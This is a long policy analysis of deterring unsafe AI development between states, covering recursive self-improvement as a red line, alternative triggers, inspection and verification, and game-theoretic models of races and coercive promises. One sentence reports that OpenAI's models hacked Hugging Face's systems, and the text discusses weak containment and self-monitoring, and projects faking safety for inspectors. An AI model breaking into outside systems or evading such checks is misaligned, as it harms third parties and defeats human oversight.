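The two thresholds, full autonomy and self-sustaining acceleration, need not coincide. Cunningham and colleagues explain that fully automated research could still fizzle out if new ideas became harder to find or computing power ran short. Self-sustaining acceleration also seems possible without full autonomy. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a "reproduction number" for AI progress, χ*a*/σ. Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training to reach the next system,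 and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements compound when the number is above 1, which can happen while people are still part of the process, provided that they pass good ideas along efficiently.

So a project could keep people in charge, stay within the permitted limit and still accelerate in a way that alarms its rivals. Burtsev adds that the acceleration may at first look like ordinary progress. He also shows that a group of laboratories can cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone, because each one's improvements help the others. A threat against individual projects would then have no obvious target. Full autonomy remains a reasonable marker for loss of control, since it removes the people who might notice that something is wrong, but it is a poorer marker for the speed that could let one state dominate.

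### Whether the red line comes too late

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, raised a version of this problem in April 2025. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Four concern the threat and its target: the threatening state must have the means and the will to act, the threatened cost must exceed what the target stands to gain, and the target must respond to costs and benefits. The other three concern the red line:

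- The target cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the line.
- The threatening state can monitor the line.
- It can communicate the line clearly.

Abecassis argues that recursion is a poor trigger for a threat. He considers its start about the last point at which a rival could react. A system that writes software on its own is acceptable, but it might soon be able to write a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, and the rival would have little time to notice the change and respond. He also objects that states approach recursion gradually. A state can practice "salami slicing," taking steps so small that none of them seems to justify an attack, and AI already speeds up AI research a little more with each new model.

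The two complaints can both be true. A gradual approach should give a rival plenty of warning, but warning helps only if the rival acts on it, and the gradual phase has no particular moment at which to act. The dangerous phase could then be short.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Abecassis is too pessimistic about the time available. They take him to mean that a recursion could outrun any response within days or weeks, but they say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If a rival had a 10 percent chance each month of finding and disabling a recursion, it would stop one that lasted two weeks only about 5 percent of the time, but one that lasted a year about 70 percent of the time.

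No one has observed a recursion, so neither side can settle the question with evidence. The 2026 estimates somewhat support Hendrycks and Khoja, since a feedback loop barely strong enough to sustain itself would grow slowly at first. But slow growth is also harder to detect. If research ran ten times faster, a rival that took three months to notice the recursion and decide what to do would face a project that had made two and a half years of progress at the normal rate.

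A late red line also requires a more effective attack. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, because developers can restore a copy of their system saved before the damage. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A delay of a few months might be enough early on, when a rival could use the time to negotiate, but it would be much less useful against a project that was nearly finished.

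Outsiders would have trouble monitoring a recursion even without sabotage threats. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that such evidence depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. A sabotage threat could make companies disclose less. If a foreign government might treat a high score on an automation index as grounds for attack, a company would have good reason to stop publishing the index or to rate its work a level lower.

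### Other possible triggers

A state could choose a different sign of unsafe conduct. The table compares recursion with three alternatives, and the reasons for the judgments follow.

| Trigger | Can a rival see it? | Does it track danger? | Can a project approach it in small steps? | Can a project comply and still advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | Poorly, without inside information | Fairly well for loss of control, less well for speed | Yes | Yes, if people direct the research |
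| Dangerous capabilities | Mostly after release | Partly, since safeguards also matter | Yes, and it may cross by accident | Hardly |
| Missing safeguards | Documents and announcements, but not daily practice | Well, if the safeguards work | Yes, as standards slip | Yes |
| Chips and data centers | Fairly easily | Loosely, and less each year | Yes, but a rival can count the steps | Only up to the limit |

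**Dangerous capabilities.** An appendix to "Superintelligence Strategy," which Abecassis quotes, lists three "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The first two describe what a system can do, regardless of who built it or how carefully. They are tempting triggers because testers can measure them, at least after a company has released the system.

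These abilities come with general progress. Abecassis explains that a developer that wants a better programming assistant will probably get a better hacker as well, and that developers have not been able to predict how good their next system will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A threat can't deter a project from crossing a line if its managers don't know they are about to cross it. A system can also cross the line after passing its tests, if somebody gives it better tools or further training.

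The virology trigger may have been out of date when Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it. They reported in the same paper that some leading systems without safeguards against bioweapons already beat experts on numerous virology benchmarks. Benchmark scores aren't the same as laboratory skill, but a state that took the trigger literally would have had several targets immediately. A project could avoid this trigger only by ceasing to make more capable systems, so in practice the trigger depends on progress. It depends on conduct only if the state limits its attacks to projects that have the capability and lack safeguards against its misuse.

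**Missing safeguards.** A state could instead threaten projects that lack specific protections. These could include a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to train or use, and containment, which keeps a system from reaching outside computers during training and tests. The state could also threaten projects that resume training after a serious incident without adding new safeguards.

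These triggers fit the purpose best because they concern conduct directly, and a project can comply with them while building more capable systems. The rule about incidents has another advantage: an incident happens on a particular date, so a project can't approach the trigger gradually. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A foreign government could read about such a pause and perhaps learn when it ended, but it would need somebody inside the company to find out whether the new safeguards worked.

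**Chips and data centers.** Abecassis would rather set the limits much earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or on how many anyone can gather in one place. Rivals can see both. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily find undeclared data centers, and they cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to build an AI system and its benchmark scores.

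Delaney warns that a state could also get around a limit on computing capacity by adding it in small steps, so that no single step provokes an attack. But a numerical limit at least lets the rival measure how far the state has gone.

The number of chips in a building is only a loose guide to danger, because the same building can run a public chatbot or recursive self-improvement. A limit on the size of a single training run would also miss most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. They also cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a fixed limit would allow a system that would have needed 27 times as much computing power when the limit was set. The limit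 might hold better than this, because other research they cite finds slower progress at small scale, about 1.5 times a year. Even at that rate, the factor after three years would be more than three.

### What an earlier limit costs

Abecassis wants deterrence that "forestalls advanced AI development altogether," and accepts that such early limits would delay some of AI's benefits. A careful project that needs more chips than the limit allows is treated the same as a careless one. The trigger is easier to observe because it no longer depends on conduct, but this also means that projects are no longer rewarded for good conduct.

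An early limit would probably not reward haste in the same way as a threat that applies only near completion. If a state strictly enforced a cap on chips, a careless project could not reach completion by rushing. There would still be other pressures to hurry. Governments might rush to build data centers before the cap took effect, and projects under the cap would have to get as much as possible out of a fixed number of chips. Every chip they used for safety research would be one fewer for making their systems more capable.

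Hendrycks and Khoja think transparency could reduce this drawback. They argue that even if recursion proves too late a red line, states that can observe each other's projects could commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins, and to more precise restrictions than a crude cap. A state that knew what a rival's chips were doing could allow a large data center that served customers and object to one that ran unsupervised research. States would start observing a project closely when it reached the early limit, and would decide whether to attack based on the conduct they found.

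This answers Abecassis's objection if states can get the transparency first. He thinks the argument is circular, because "Superintelligence Strategy" expects the threat of sabotage to get inspectors access, but a credible threat against a recursion already requires someone to have seen inside the project. Satellite images of data centers might be enough to start the process, but they can't support the finer restrictions.

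### A dangerous project that passes every check

Suppose that a state solved these problems and announced a list of requirements covering all four triggers. A rival project then meets every one of them:

- A person signs off on each change that its AI systems make to their successors, but she approves hundreds a day and understands few of them.
- Its systems score below the limits for virology and hacking, because the testers did not give them the tools that a determined user would.
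- It has a safety case, which rests mainly on a survey of its own staff.
- It contains its systems with a monitor, which is a copy of the system it monitors.
- After an incident it added a safeguard, which blocks that one method of attack.
- It stays below the cap on chips, and its algorithms improve every month.

The project is dangerous, and the threat gives its managers no reason to change anything. They could be cynics who do only what a rival can see, or sincere people who think that meeting the list makes the project safe. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to expect this even with a well-designed list. They argue that controlling a recursion takes a continual process, because new problems keep appearing and no fixed solution will keep up.

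A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how hard it can be to judge a safety argument from the outside. METR (2026) examined the AI research and development part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation. METR did not accuse Anthropic of pretending, but a rule that only required a document would have counted this report as compliance.

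Numerical requirements are just as easy to satisfy for show. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. If a rival demanded 10 percent, a project could get there by running large, useless safety experiments or by relabeling ordinary experiments as safety research.

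The temptation to fake care depends on how close the race is. In the earlier worked example, a fast route took 12 months with a 30 percent risk of an accident, and a careful route took 24 months with a 10 percent risk. A third "show" route, again with invented numbers, takes 14 months, carries a 28 percent risk and looks exactly like the careful route from outside. Without a competitor, genuine care remains better than show unless the rival mistakenly attacks compliant projects at more than 6 percent a month, because the government has its own reasons to avoid an accident with or without the list.

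Now add a competitor with a 5.8 percent monthly chance of finishing first, which makes the fast and careful routes equally attractive when there is no threat. Suppose that the threatening state attacks openly careless projects at a rate of 8 percent a month and compliant-looking ones at 2 percent:

| Route | Value to the government | Chance that the project causes an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.077 | 5.7% |
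| Careful | 0.124 | 1.5% |
| Show | 0.148 | 9.4% |

The government does best by putting on a show of care, but this is also the choice most likely to end in an accident, because the rival leaves the project alone long enough for one to happen. With a competitor this close, a show of care is a better choice than real care whenever the rate of mistaken attacks exceeds about 0.2 percent a month. The threat does deter open carelessness, but it pushes the government toward a project that is hardly any safer and whose carelessness is harder to detect.

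A better list would reduce the problem by including requirements that test whether safeguards work, which would make safety take longer to fake. If convincing fakery took 20 months instead of 14, it would save little time over taking real care, and the government would do better to take real care. Outside experts could, for example, try to break the containment or plant a harmful change in the code to see whether the human reviewer catches it. They would need to be inside the project to do either.

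Rivals may also disagree on what is safe, even when both are honest. The threatening state might consider the copied monitor worthless because a system could overlook its own faults, while the project's engineers might trust it more than a tired human reviewer. METR and Anthropic reached different judgments about the same report, even though both take the risks seriously and neither was threatening the other. Governments may not even agree that the risks are serious. Ghaffary reports that Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" in September 2026, the same week that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged a slower pace. A government that sees no danger will take a demand for safeguards as a pretext, and a rival that fears even a well-controlled project would have a motive to use the demand that way.

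States could avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing on a few procedures without agreeing on the reasons for them. They might prohibit AI systems from starting to train a successor without a named person's approval, and prohibit restarting a training run after an escape until the developer has explained how it happened. These rules would catch a project that had handed everything to its AI systems, but the project described here would pass because its reviewer approves everything she is sent.

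## Threats triggered by refusing verification

A verification-based threat depends on whether a laboratory lets inspectors in, which a foreign government can observe. The threatening state therefore does not have to judge from abroad whether the project is safe, when it can't tell, for example, whether the laboratory's reviewer understands what she approves.

### Refusal as the offense

A flat refusal is deliberate and happens on a particular date, whereas a project might exceed a limit on hacking ability by accident. Obstruction is harder to judge, because a laboratory that postpones a visit for two weeks, citing a power failure, may be telling the truth or may be moving equipment. Whoever makes the threat therefore has to specify in advance how much delay counts as refusal.

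In "Superintelligence Strategy," inspection mainly gives a potential attacker information, so that it does not have to rely on spies alone when deciding whether to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to treating refusal as an offense, because they take a rival's fortifications and dismissal of transparency as signs of hostile intent.

A threat triggered only by refusing inspection doesn't reward a project for being careful. Suppose a careless project admits inspectors, who find that its AI systems are designing their own successors while the staff only watch. The project has complied with the demand, so if the threatening state does nothing more, the threat has gained access for inspectors without making the project safer. If the state punishes the project for what the inspectors found, it is also making a threat based on conduct, using the better evidence that the inspection provided.

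The state would therefore need to threaten penalties for both unsafe conduct and refusing inspection, and the penalty for refusing would have to be at least as heavy as the penalty for what an inspection might reveal. Otherwise a careless project would do better to refuse. Drunk-driving laws have the same problem, and many punish a driver who refuses a breath test about as severely as one who fails it.

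### The circularity objection

In MIRI's critique of MAIM, Abecassis objected that a state would need to see inside a project before it could make the threat meant to get its inspectors in. Making refusal the trigger partly solves this problem, because a state can tell that a rival has refused inspection without seeing inside the project. But the state still has to know which sites to inspect. A rival could admit inspectors to every site it has declared and do its dangerous work at an undeclared one. The state must also be willing to carry out the threat. It would have trouble justifying an attack on a data center for refusing inspection alone, without evidence of anything dangerous inside, and the data center's owner would know this.

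Abecassis suggests that the state could instead threaten AI projects that are not destabilizing, or assets unrelated to AI, such as ports and power stations, which an attacker can find without inspections. He has doubts about the idea because it seems to have no precedent, states have good reason to resist such blackmail, and any transparency won this way would need close scrutiny before anyone trusted it. But he thinks a state might have no better option short of war.

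The doubts seem justified. Destroying a port leaves a hidden laboratory running, so carrying out the threat would not make anyone safer. Threatening a port also replaces denial with punishment, which Abecassis says is often considered more escalatory. Threatening harmless AI projects would be worse for safety, because a careful company could lose its data center after its government refused inspectors access to a different one. The company would have a reason to lobby for inspections, but being careful would no longer protect it.

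A milder threat than an attack would be to withhold chips. A state that controls part of the supply could make deliveries conditional on inspections, and a rival that refused inspection would lose its next shipment. Only countries that the rival depends on for chips could make this threat, and it would work only until the rival can make good chips itself.

Another way out of the circle starts from what a state can already see. The sequence could run as follows:

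1. Satellites and trade records reveal a new data center large enough to matter.
2. The state asks what it is for and requests a visit.
3. If the rival refuses, the state responds with a small step, such as a public accusation or a delay in chip deliveries.
4. If the rival agrees, the visit shows the state what to ask about next, and later requests become more specific.

The first request requires only a visible building, not inside information. Making a request before carrying out a threat also makes some mistakes less dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers, imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. That mistake could lead to sabotage if the threat were triggered by progress, but if it were triggered by refusal, the officials would first request a visit,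 which China could accept with little to lose if the chips were for cloud computing.

Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that deterrence can begin with what each country can do on its own and develop into international verification. They add that states won't hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason.

The approach fails if dangerous work no longer needs large buildings. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only if states can see a great deal of each other's projects. They think visibility is probably high while the most advanced training requires many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change. Arnold gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 system surprised American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less infrastructure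 than leading American systems needed, and credited this partly to better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

There may also be too many sites to inspect. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced systems, each somewhat decentralized. Barnett and Scher list how to move from mutual threats to a verified agreement as an open research question. They suggest that credible promises of non-aggression or a share of the benefits might help, which implies that threats alone may not be enough.

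### What a refusal proves

A state can punish a project for refusing verification without believing that the project is dangerous. In practice, it will want reason to think so, because otherwise it may be attacking careful projects that value their privacy. It therefore matters how strongly a refusal suggests danger.

One argument is that refusing inspection reveals nearly everything about how dangerous a project is. Suppose that ten projects have danger levels from 1 to 10, one at each level, and that inspection reveals the level accurately and has no other downside. If every project refuses, rivals assume that each is average, at 5.5. The projects at levels 1 to 5 are safer than that, so they invite inspectors. The average among the rest rises to 8, which gives the projects at 6 and 7 a reason to do the same. If this process, which economists call unraveling, worked perfectly, it would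 continue until only the project at level 10, which has nothing to gain from inspection, still refused.

Refusing inspection is much weaker evidence of danger when honest projects have secrets. Suppose projects range from level 1, the safest, to level 10, and each finds inspection as unwelcome as two extra points of suspicion, because inspectors might steal its methods or learn where to plant explosives. Projects at levels 1 to 5 still accept inspection, but those at levels 6 to 10 refuse. If inspection is as unwelcome as four extra points, only the project at level 1 accepts. A refusal then shows only that a project is not the very safest, which rivals could have guessed anyway.

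Some honest projects would also look suspicious because they had fortified their laboratories, which keeps out thieves and terrorists as well as foreign saboteurs. Barnett and Scher explain that a stable standoff would require security strong enough to stop AI systems from spreading to non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to look inside and interfere. A careful project could easily make its security too strong for rivals to do this, and Hendrycks and Khoja would then treat that security as evidence of hostile intent.

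Most projects that refuse inspection may be honest, even if violators are more likely to refuse. In a hypothetical group of 100 projects, 20 violate the agreed rules, and violators refuse inspection 90 percent of the time while honest projects refuse 30 percent of the time. This means 18 violators and 24 honest projects refuse, so a project that refuses has only a 43 percent chance of being a violator. A state that sabotaged every project that refused would sabotage more honest projects than violators.

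Now suppose the inspectors can check the rules without learning the project's secrets, and honest refusals fall to 5 percent. Only 4 honest projects refuse, and a refuser is a violator with a probability of 82 percent. The table adds a middle case and a second case in which violations are rarer:

| Share of projects that violate | If 30% of honest projects refuse | If 15% refuse | If 5% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
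| 20% | 43% | 60% | 82% |
| 5% | 14% | 24% | 49% |

When violations are rare, refusing even a good confidential check is poor evidence of a violation. A state would need other evidence, such as a suspicious purchase of chips, before acting.

Pressure could also make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation. Hendrycks and Khoja specify that their stubborn rival has already endured smaller acts of sabotage. If such sabotage persuades honest projects to accept inspection while violators still refuse, the probability that a refusing project is in violation rises, moving to the right along the table. However, a proud government might harden its position under attack, whatever its laboratories were doing, which would lower the probability and move it to the left.

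If refusal brings sabotage, some violators will admit the inspectors and try to fool them. If half of the violators who would have refused now accept, 9 refuse and 11 accept. With 5 percent of honest projects refusing, there is still a 69 percent chance that a refuser is a violator. But 11 of the 87 projects that accept are now violators, up from 2 of 78. The more the threat discourages refusal, the more important it is that inspectors can detect deception.

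### What outsiders could verify in late 2026

The methods for checking an AI project differ in what they could establish and in how far anyone has tried them:

| Check | What it could establish | What it would miss | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | That a chip is near a known place | Chips that don't respond, and what any chip is doing | Proposed for use between states |
| Workload checks | That a declared training run matches its records | Undeclared work, and whether people directed it | Proposed for use between states |
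| AI-assisted inspection | Answers drawn from secret records without revealing them | Records withheld or forged | Proposed for use between states |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily practice and unreleased systems | Work at other sites, and whatever the staff conceal | Outside evaluators have assessed companies, but not for a rival state |

To check a chip's location, a computer at a known place sends it a question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. This can show that an exported chip is still roughly where its buyer said it would be. But it can't show whether the chip is serving customers or running unsupervised research, and it can't locate a smuggled chip that its owner has disconnected.

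**Workload checks** are meant to show what the chips are doing. A developer could save copies of its system at intervals during training, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen intervals to see whether the results match. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the intervals, rerunning 60 randomly chosen intervals would catch at least one falsified one about 95 percent of the time.

Sampling can't find a training run that the developer never declared, so inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared work accounts for all of the chips' time. Even then, these checks could miss recursive self-improvement, because an experiment leaves much the same trace whether a person or an AI system ordered it. In 2025, Barnett and Scher still listed how to monitor known computing power for violations among their research questions.

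An AI system could read a project's confidential records inside a sealed facility, answer a few agreed questions, and then be erased. If both sides trusted the system, this would reduce refusals by projects that are following the rules. Arnold objected in August 2025 that tools for AI-assisted verification did not yet exist and might not exist until it was too late. Hendrycks and Khoja replied a month later that recent work had given an early but promising picture of how such measures could work.

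Those two judgments are compatible, because a design can be promising before it becomes a working tool. Each side would also have to make sure that the other had not trained the inspector to overlook something or leak secrets.

**Embedded evaluators** are outside experts who work within a company and can see its unreleased systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives METR as an example of an organization that could play this role, and cites METR's May 2026 pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Of the four methods, this one has the most practical experience behind it, and it is the only one that could let evaluators directly observe whether a human reviewer understands what she approves.

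That experience comes from evaluators and companies that were not enemies. American companies have begun to accept more scrutiny at home. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord sets no penalties. Washington and Beijing would probably not accept approval from an auditor in the other's country. A threat between them that depended on verification would need evaluators whom both governments trusted, and no such group exists yet.

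The easiest of these methods to use between hostile states reveal the least about how a project behaves. A state could demand chip location checks fairly soon and treat refusal as suspicious, but a project that agreed would show only where its chips were.

### Whether being seen calms a race

Rivals learn more about each other through inspection, and this might make a race more dangerous. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams race to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to go faster. The danger increases as the teams know more about each other's capabilities.

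A simplified version with two teams and invented numbers shows how this can happen:

- Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and 2, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
- The team with the higher skill minus safety finishes first.
- The winner avoids an accident with a probability equal to its safety level. Each team values winning safely at 1 and every other outcome at 0.

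If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose full safety. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise a team's chance of winning from 50 to about 50.5 percent, but it would also add a 1 percent chance of ruining that victory, leaving the team very slightly worse off.

If both teams know both skill levels, the leader can't choose a safety level higher than its lead without risking defeat. With a lead of 0.3, for example, any safety level above 0.3 would let the other team win by cutting its own safety. At a safety level of 0.3, the chance of an accident is 70 percent. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance is 42 percent, compared with zero when neither team knew either skill level.

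Knowledge is harmful here because the teams learn how close the race is but can't use that information to make restraint worthwhile. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't watch the other team cut corners and then respond.

In "Cooperating against Catastrophe," Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can respond to each other by changing speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and both firms risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of it. They can both hold back if each expects that speeding up would make the other race too. Secrecy undermines this restraint because a cheating firm keeps the lead it builds before its rival notices. For example, if safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, six months of secrecy gives the cheating firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

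The effect of secrecy depends on how dangerous the technology is:

- When the danger is low, joint restraint fails however quickly each firm sees what the other is doing.
- When the danger is high enough, restraint can last however long the delay.
- In between, it can last only if the delay is shorter than some limit.

Better inspection therefore helps to sustain restraint only in the middle range. In that range, the longest tolerable delay can be quite sensitive to the level of risk. With one set of the paper's parameters, and assuming that the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, raising that risk from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the longest tolerable delay. Governments that doubt the danger would therefore need the fastest inspections, which is a problem for a threat meant to reassure skeptics. Inspection also doesn't guarantee restraint in the model. Racing remains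 a stable outcome at every delay, because a firm that already expects the other to race has no reason to change its plans when it sees the other racing.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related problem in which a firm can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. The firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to any disaster its rival causes. If the news travels slowly enough, it can be rational for both firms to race until disaster strikes, even though both would stop if each could see immediately whether the other had stopped.

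In the paper's numerical example, a race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, but endless racing sustains itself only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. The firms are willing to stop despite long delays because they care a great deal about the profits they would earn after a safe stop. A more impatient firm would stop only if news arrived faster.

The paper then adds distrust. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Faster news now has two effects. It makes stopping first less risky, because a reasonable rival will follow sooner. It also makes waiting more attractive, because a firm can keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, though neither stops if both wait for proof.

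Moderately better transparency can therefore do harm when trust is intermediate. In one case, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. If news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms might both stop at once or might race to ruin. If it arrives somewhat faster, every outcome involves racing to ruin. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.6 units.

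This is a reason to avoid half-measures, but in the example the harm occurs only if each firm gives its rival roughly a 7 to 12 percent chance of being reasonable. If the firms trust each other more than that, faster news never eliminates the chance of stopping, and once news is fast enough, being the first to stop becomes worthwhile.

The models disagree mainly because they assume players can do different things with the information. In the 2016 model, a team learns its rival's strength but can't respond to its choices. In the two 2026 models, a firm learns what its rival has done and can respond. Inspections that continued throughout a project would be closer to the 2026 models, while a visit that revealed how far ahead a project was, with no follow-up, would be closer to the 2016 one.

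"Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI" describes a more drastic kind of openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. In the paper's model, no laboratory can then get ahead, and each bears all of the danger that its own research adds, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In an illustrative calculation, three racing laboratories finish the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while at the coordinated pace they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent.

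Inspecting a project's safety work is much less effective. In the same model, requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would still leave the chance of catastrophe at about 54 percent, because each laboratory would gain just as much from going faster. The White House Accord's audits have the same limitation because they check safety but do not limit speed.

Hostile states are unlikely to publish everything, and doing so would conflict with the confidential checks that would make honest projects less likely to refuse. A confidential check protects a project's secrets, and therefore its lead and the prize for winning. It could still support restraint in the way that "Cooperating against Catastrophe" describes, if the inspectors promptly reported that a project had exceeded the agreed pace. They could do that without revealing the project's methods, and perhaps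 without revealing exactly how far ahead it was, which is the knowledge that made outcomes worse in the 2016 model.

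## Why a project that complies may still expect to be attacked

A laboratory may keep people in charge of its research, admit inspectors and answer their questions honestly, but its managers still have to decide whether they believe the threatening state will leave them alone. The threat's power to deter depends on that belief. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explained that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries an implied promise, "And if you stop I won't."

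A threat without a promise to spare those who comply can encourage the conduct it forbids. Schelling pointed out, in connection with surprise attacks, that an enemy who expects an attack anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it "even more quickly." Similarly, if intelligence recursions are forbidden, a laboratory that expects sabotage however carefully it works has a reason to start one before it is sabotaged.

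A broken promise weakens the incentive to be careful just as much as the mistaken attacks in the earlier worked example do, because the careful project is attacked either way.

A promise to spare a project that complies is harder to believe in compellence than in deterrence. The only evidence Schelling could suggest for a compellent promise was a long record of keeping one's word, and no state has a public record of keeping promises about AI sabotage. Schelling added that surprises during a coercive campaign tempt the coercer to change its aims. A demand for a human reviewer could easily grow into a demand for two reviewers and then for a smaller data center, with a reasonable argument for each.

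### How power weakens a promise

Most research on coercion is about what makes threats believable. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) gives equal weight to what makes a target believe the promise that it will be left alone if it complies. In their theory, power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so, because a state that would probably win a fight can also make another demand after the target has given in. A strong state can make up for this with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by not pressing its advantage over those who complied in the past.

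The Korean War has been cited as an example of a promise that failed. According to one historian, the American advance into North Korea in October 1950 convinced Mao that war with the United States was coming whatever he did, so he dismissed later American promises of restraint.

To test the theory, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents played policy advisers in an imagined crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus, and threatens to pressure American forces in the East China Sea if Washington refuses. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region, and also varied whether China had kept a 2020 territorial deal with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

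The table gives the average answers, before any adjustment for respondents' backgrounds. Higher numbers mean more confidence or more willingness to resist.

| | US stronger | China stronger | China pressed Vietnam for more | China kept the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that China would leave US forces alone if it got the islands (five-point scale) | 1.99 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 2.06 |
| Belief that China would carry out its threat if refused (five-point scale) | 1.78 | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
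| Willingness to resist the demand (four-point scale) | 1.82 | 1.64 | 1.89 | 1.60 |

A reputation for restraint made China's promise more believable without making its threat less believable, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. Military superiority weakened the promise, as the theory predicts, but it strengthened the threat about twice as much, so China still gained overall from being stronger.

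Cebul and colleagues don't expect that balance to hold everywhere. Their median respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat much more convincing. If a target already believes the threat, extra power may mostly make the promise less convincing. An AI company that has just lost a month of training to a foreign cyberattack is probably in that position. It would learn little about the attacker's resolve from a second attack, but it might well conclude that the attacks will never stop.

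The effects were modest. China's record with Vietnam explained only about 2 percent of the variation in how far respondents trusted its promise. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, whereas officials would make the real decision. The researchers argue that this makes the survey a hard test, because officials are better at anticipating an opponent's later moves and should worry more about whether promises will be kept. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

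They also suggest, but have not tested, that promises matter most when future disputes are likely to resemble the present one, because a state that gives way now reveals how it will behave next time. Disputes over AI fit this description unusually well, since each new generation of systems would raise the same questions as the last. A government that gave way over one generation would expect its rival to make demands about the next.

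### The assurance dilemma

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. The steps a coercer takes to make its threat believable make its promise of restraint less believable. A coercer could restrict or destroy its means of attack to make its promise more believable, but then nobody would fear its threat. Governments tend to attend only to the threat. Pauly counted the threats and coercive assurances in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found 13 times as many threats as assurances.

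A state can make a threat of AI sabotage very believable by hiding malicious code in a rival's data center and letting the rival find some of it. But the rival will then assume that there is more, and complying with the state's demand doesn't remove it.

A coercer may punish a target that has already given in, even though doing so costs money and damages the coercer's reputation. Pauly's first explanation is that the coercer may never have meant its offer. Japan, for example, kept sending diplomats to Washington in 1941 after it had decided on war. A coercer may also see a benefit in hurting a target whose concessions have weakened it, or want to make an example of the target. An AI project has particular reason to worry, because the state demanding that it slow down is probably also its competitor. A government that agrees to 12 extra months of testing gives its rival 12 months to catch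 up, and the rival could use sabotage to extend the delay to 24.

When two parties have several disputes, settling one can still leave the threat of attack in place because of the others. Schelling found at home that his vague threats of anger lost all force once one of his children pointed out that he was already angry. The United States and China disagree about chips, trade and Taiwan as well as AI. Delaney observes that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, Chinese attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. In that case, a laboratory's safety record would have little effect on whether it was attacked.

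Even a coercer that intends to keep its promise may be unable to control its partners. In 1757, during the Seven Years' War, a French general agreed to let the British garrison of Fort William Henry leave in safety. His Native allies had traveled hundreds of miles for plunder and did not accept the terms, and some of them attacked the retreating column. An AI project could also be sabotaged by more than one country. Delaney thinks that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because it has no other way to compete in AI. If China kept its word but Russia had a 3 percent chance of attacking each month, a 24-month American project would still have a 52 percent chance of being attacked.

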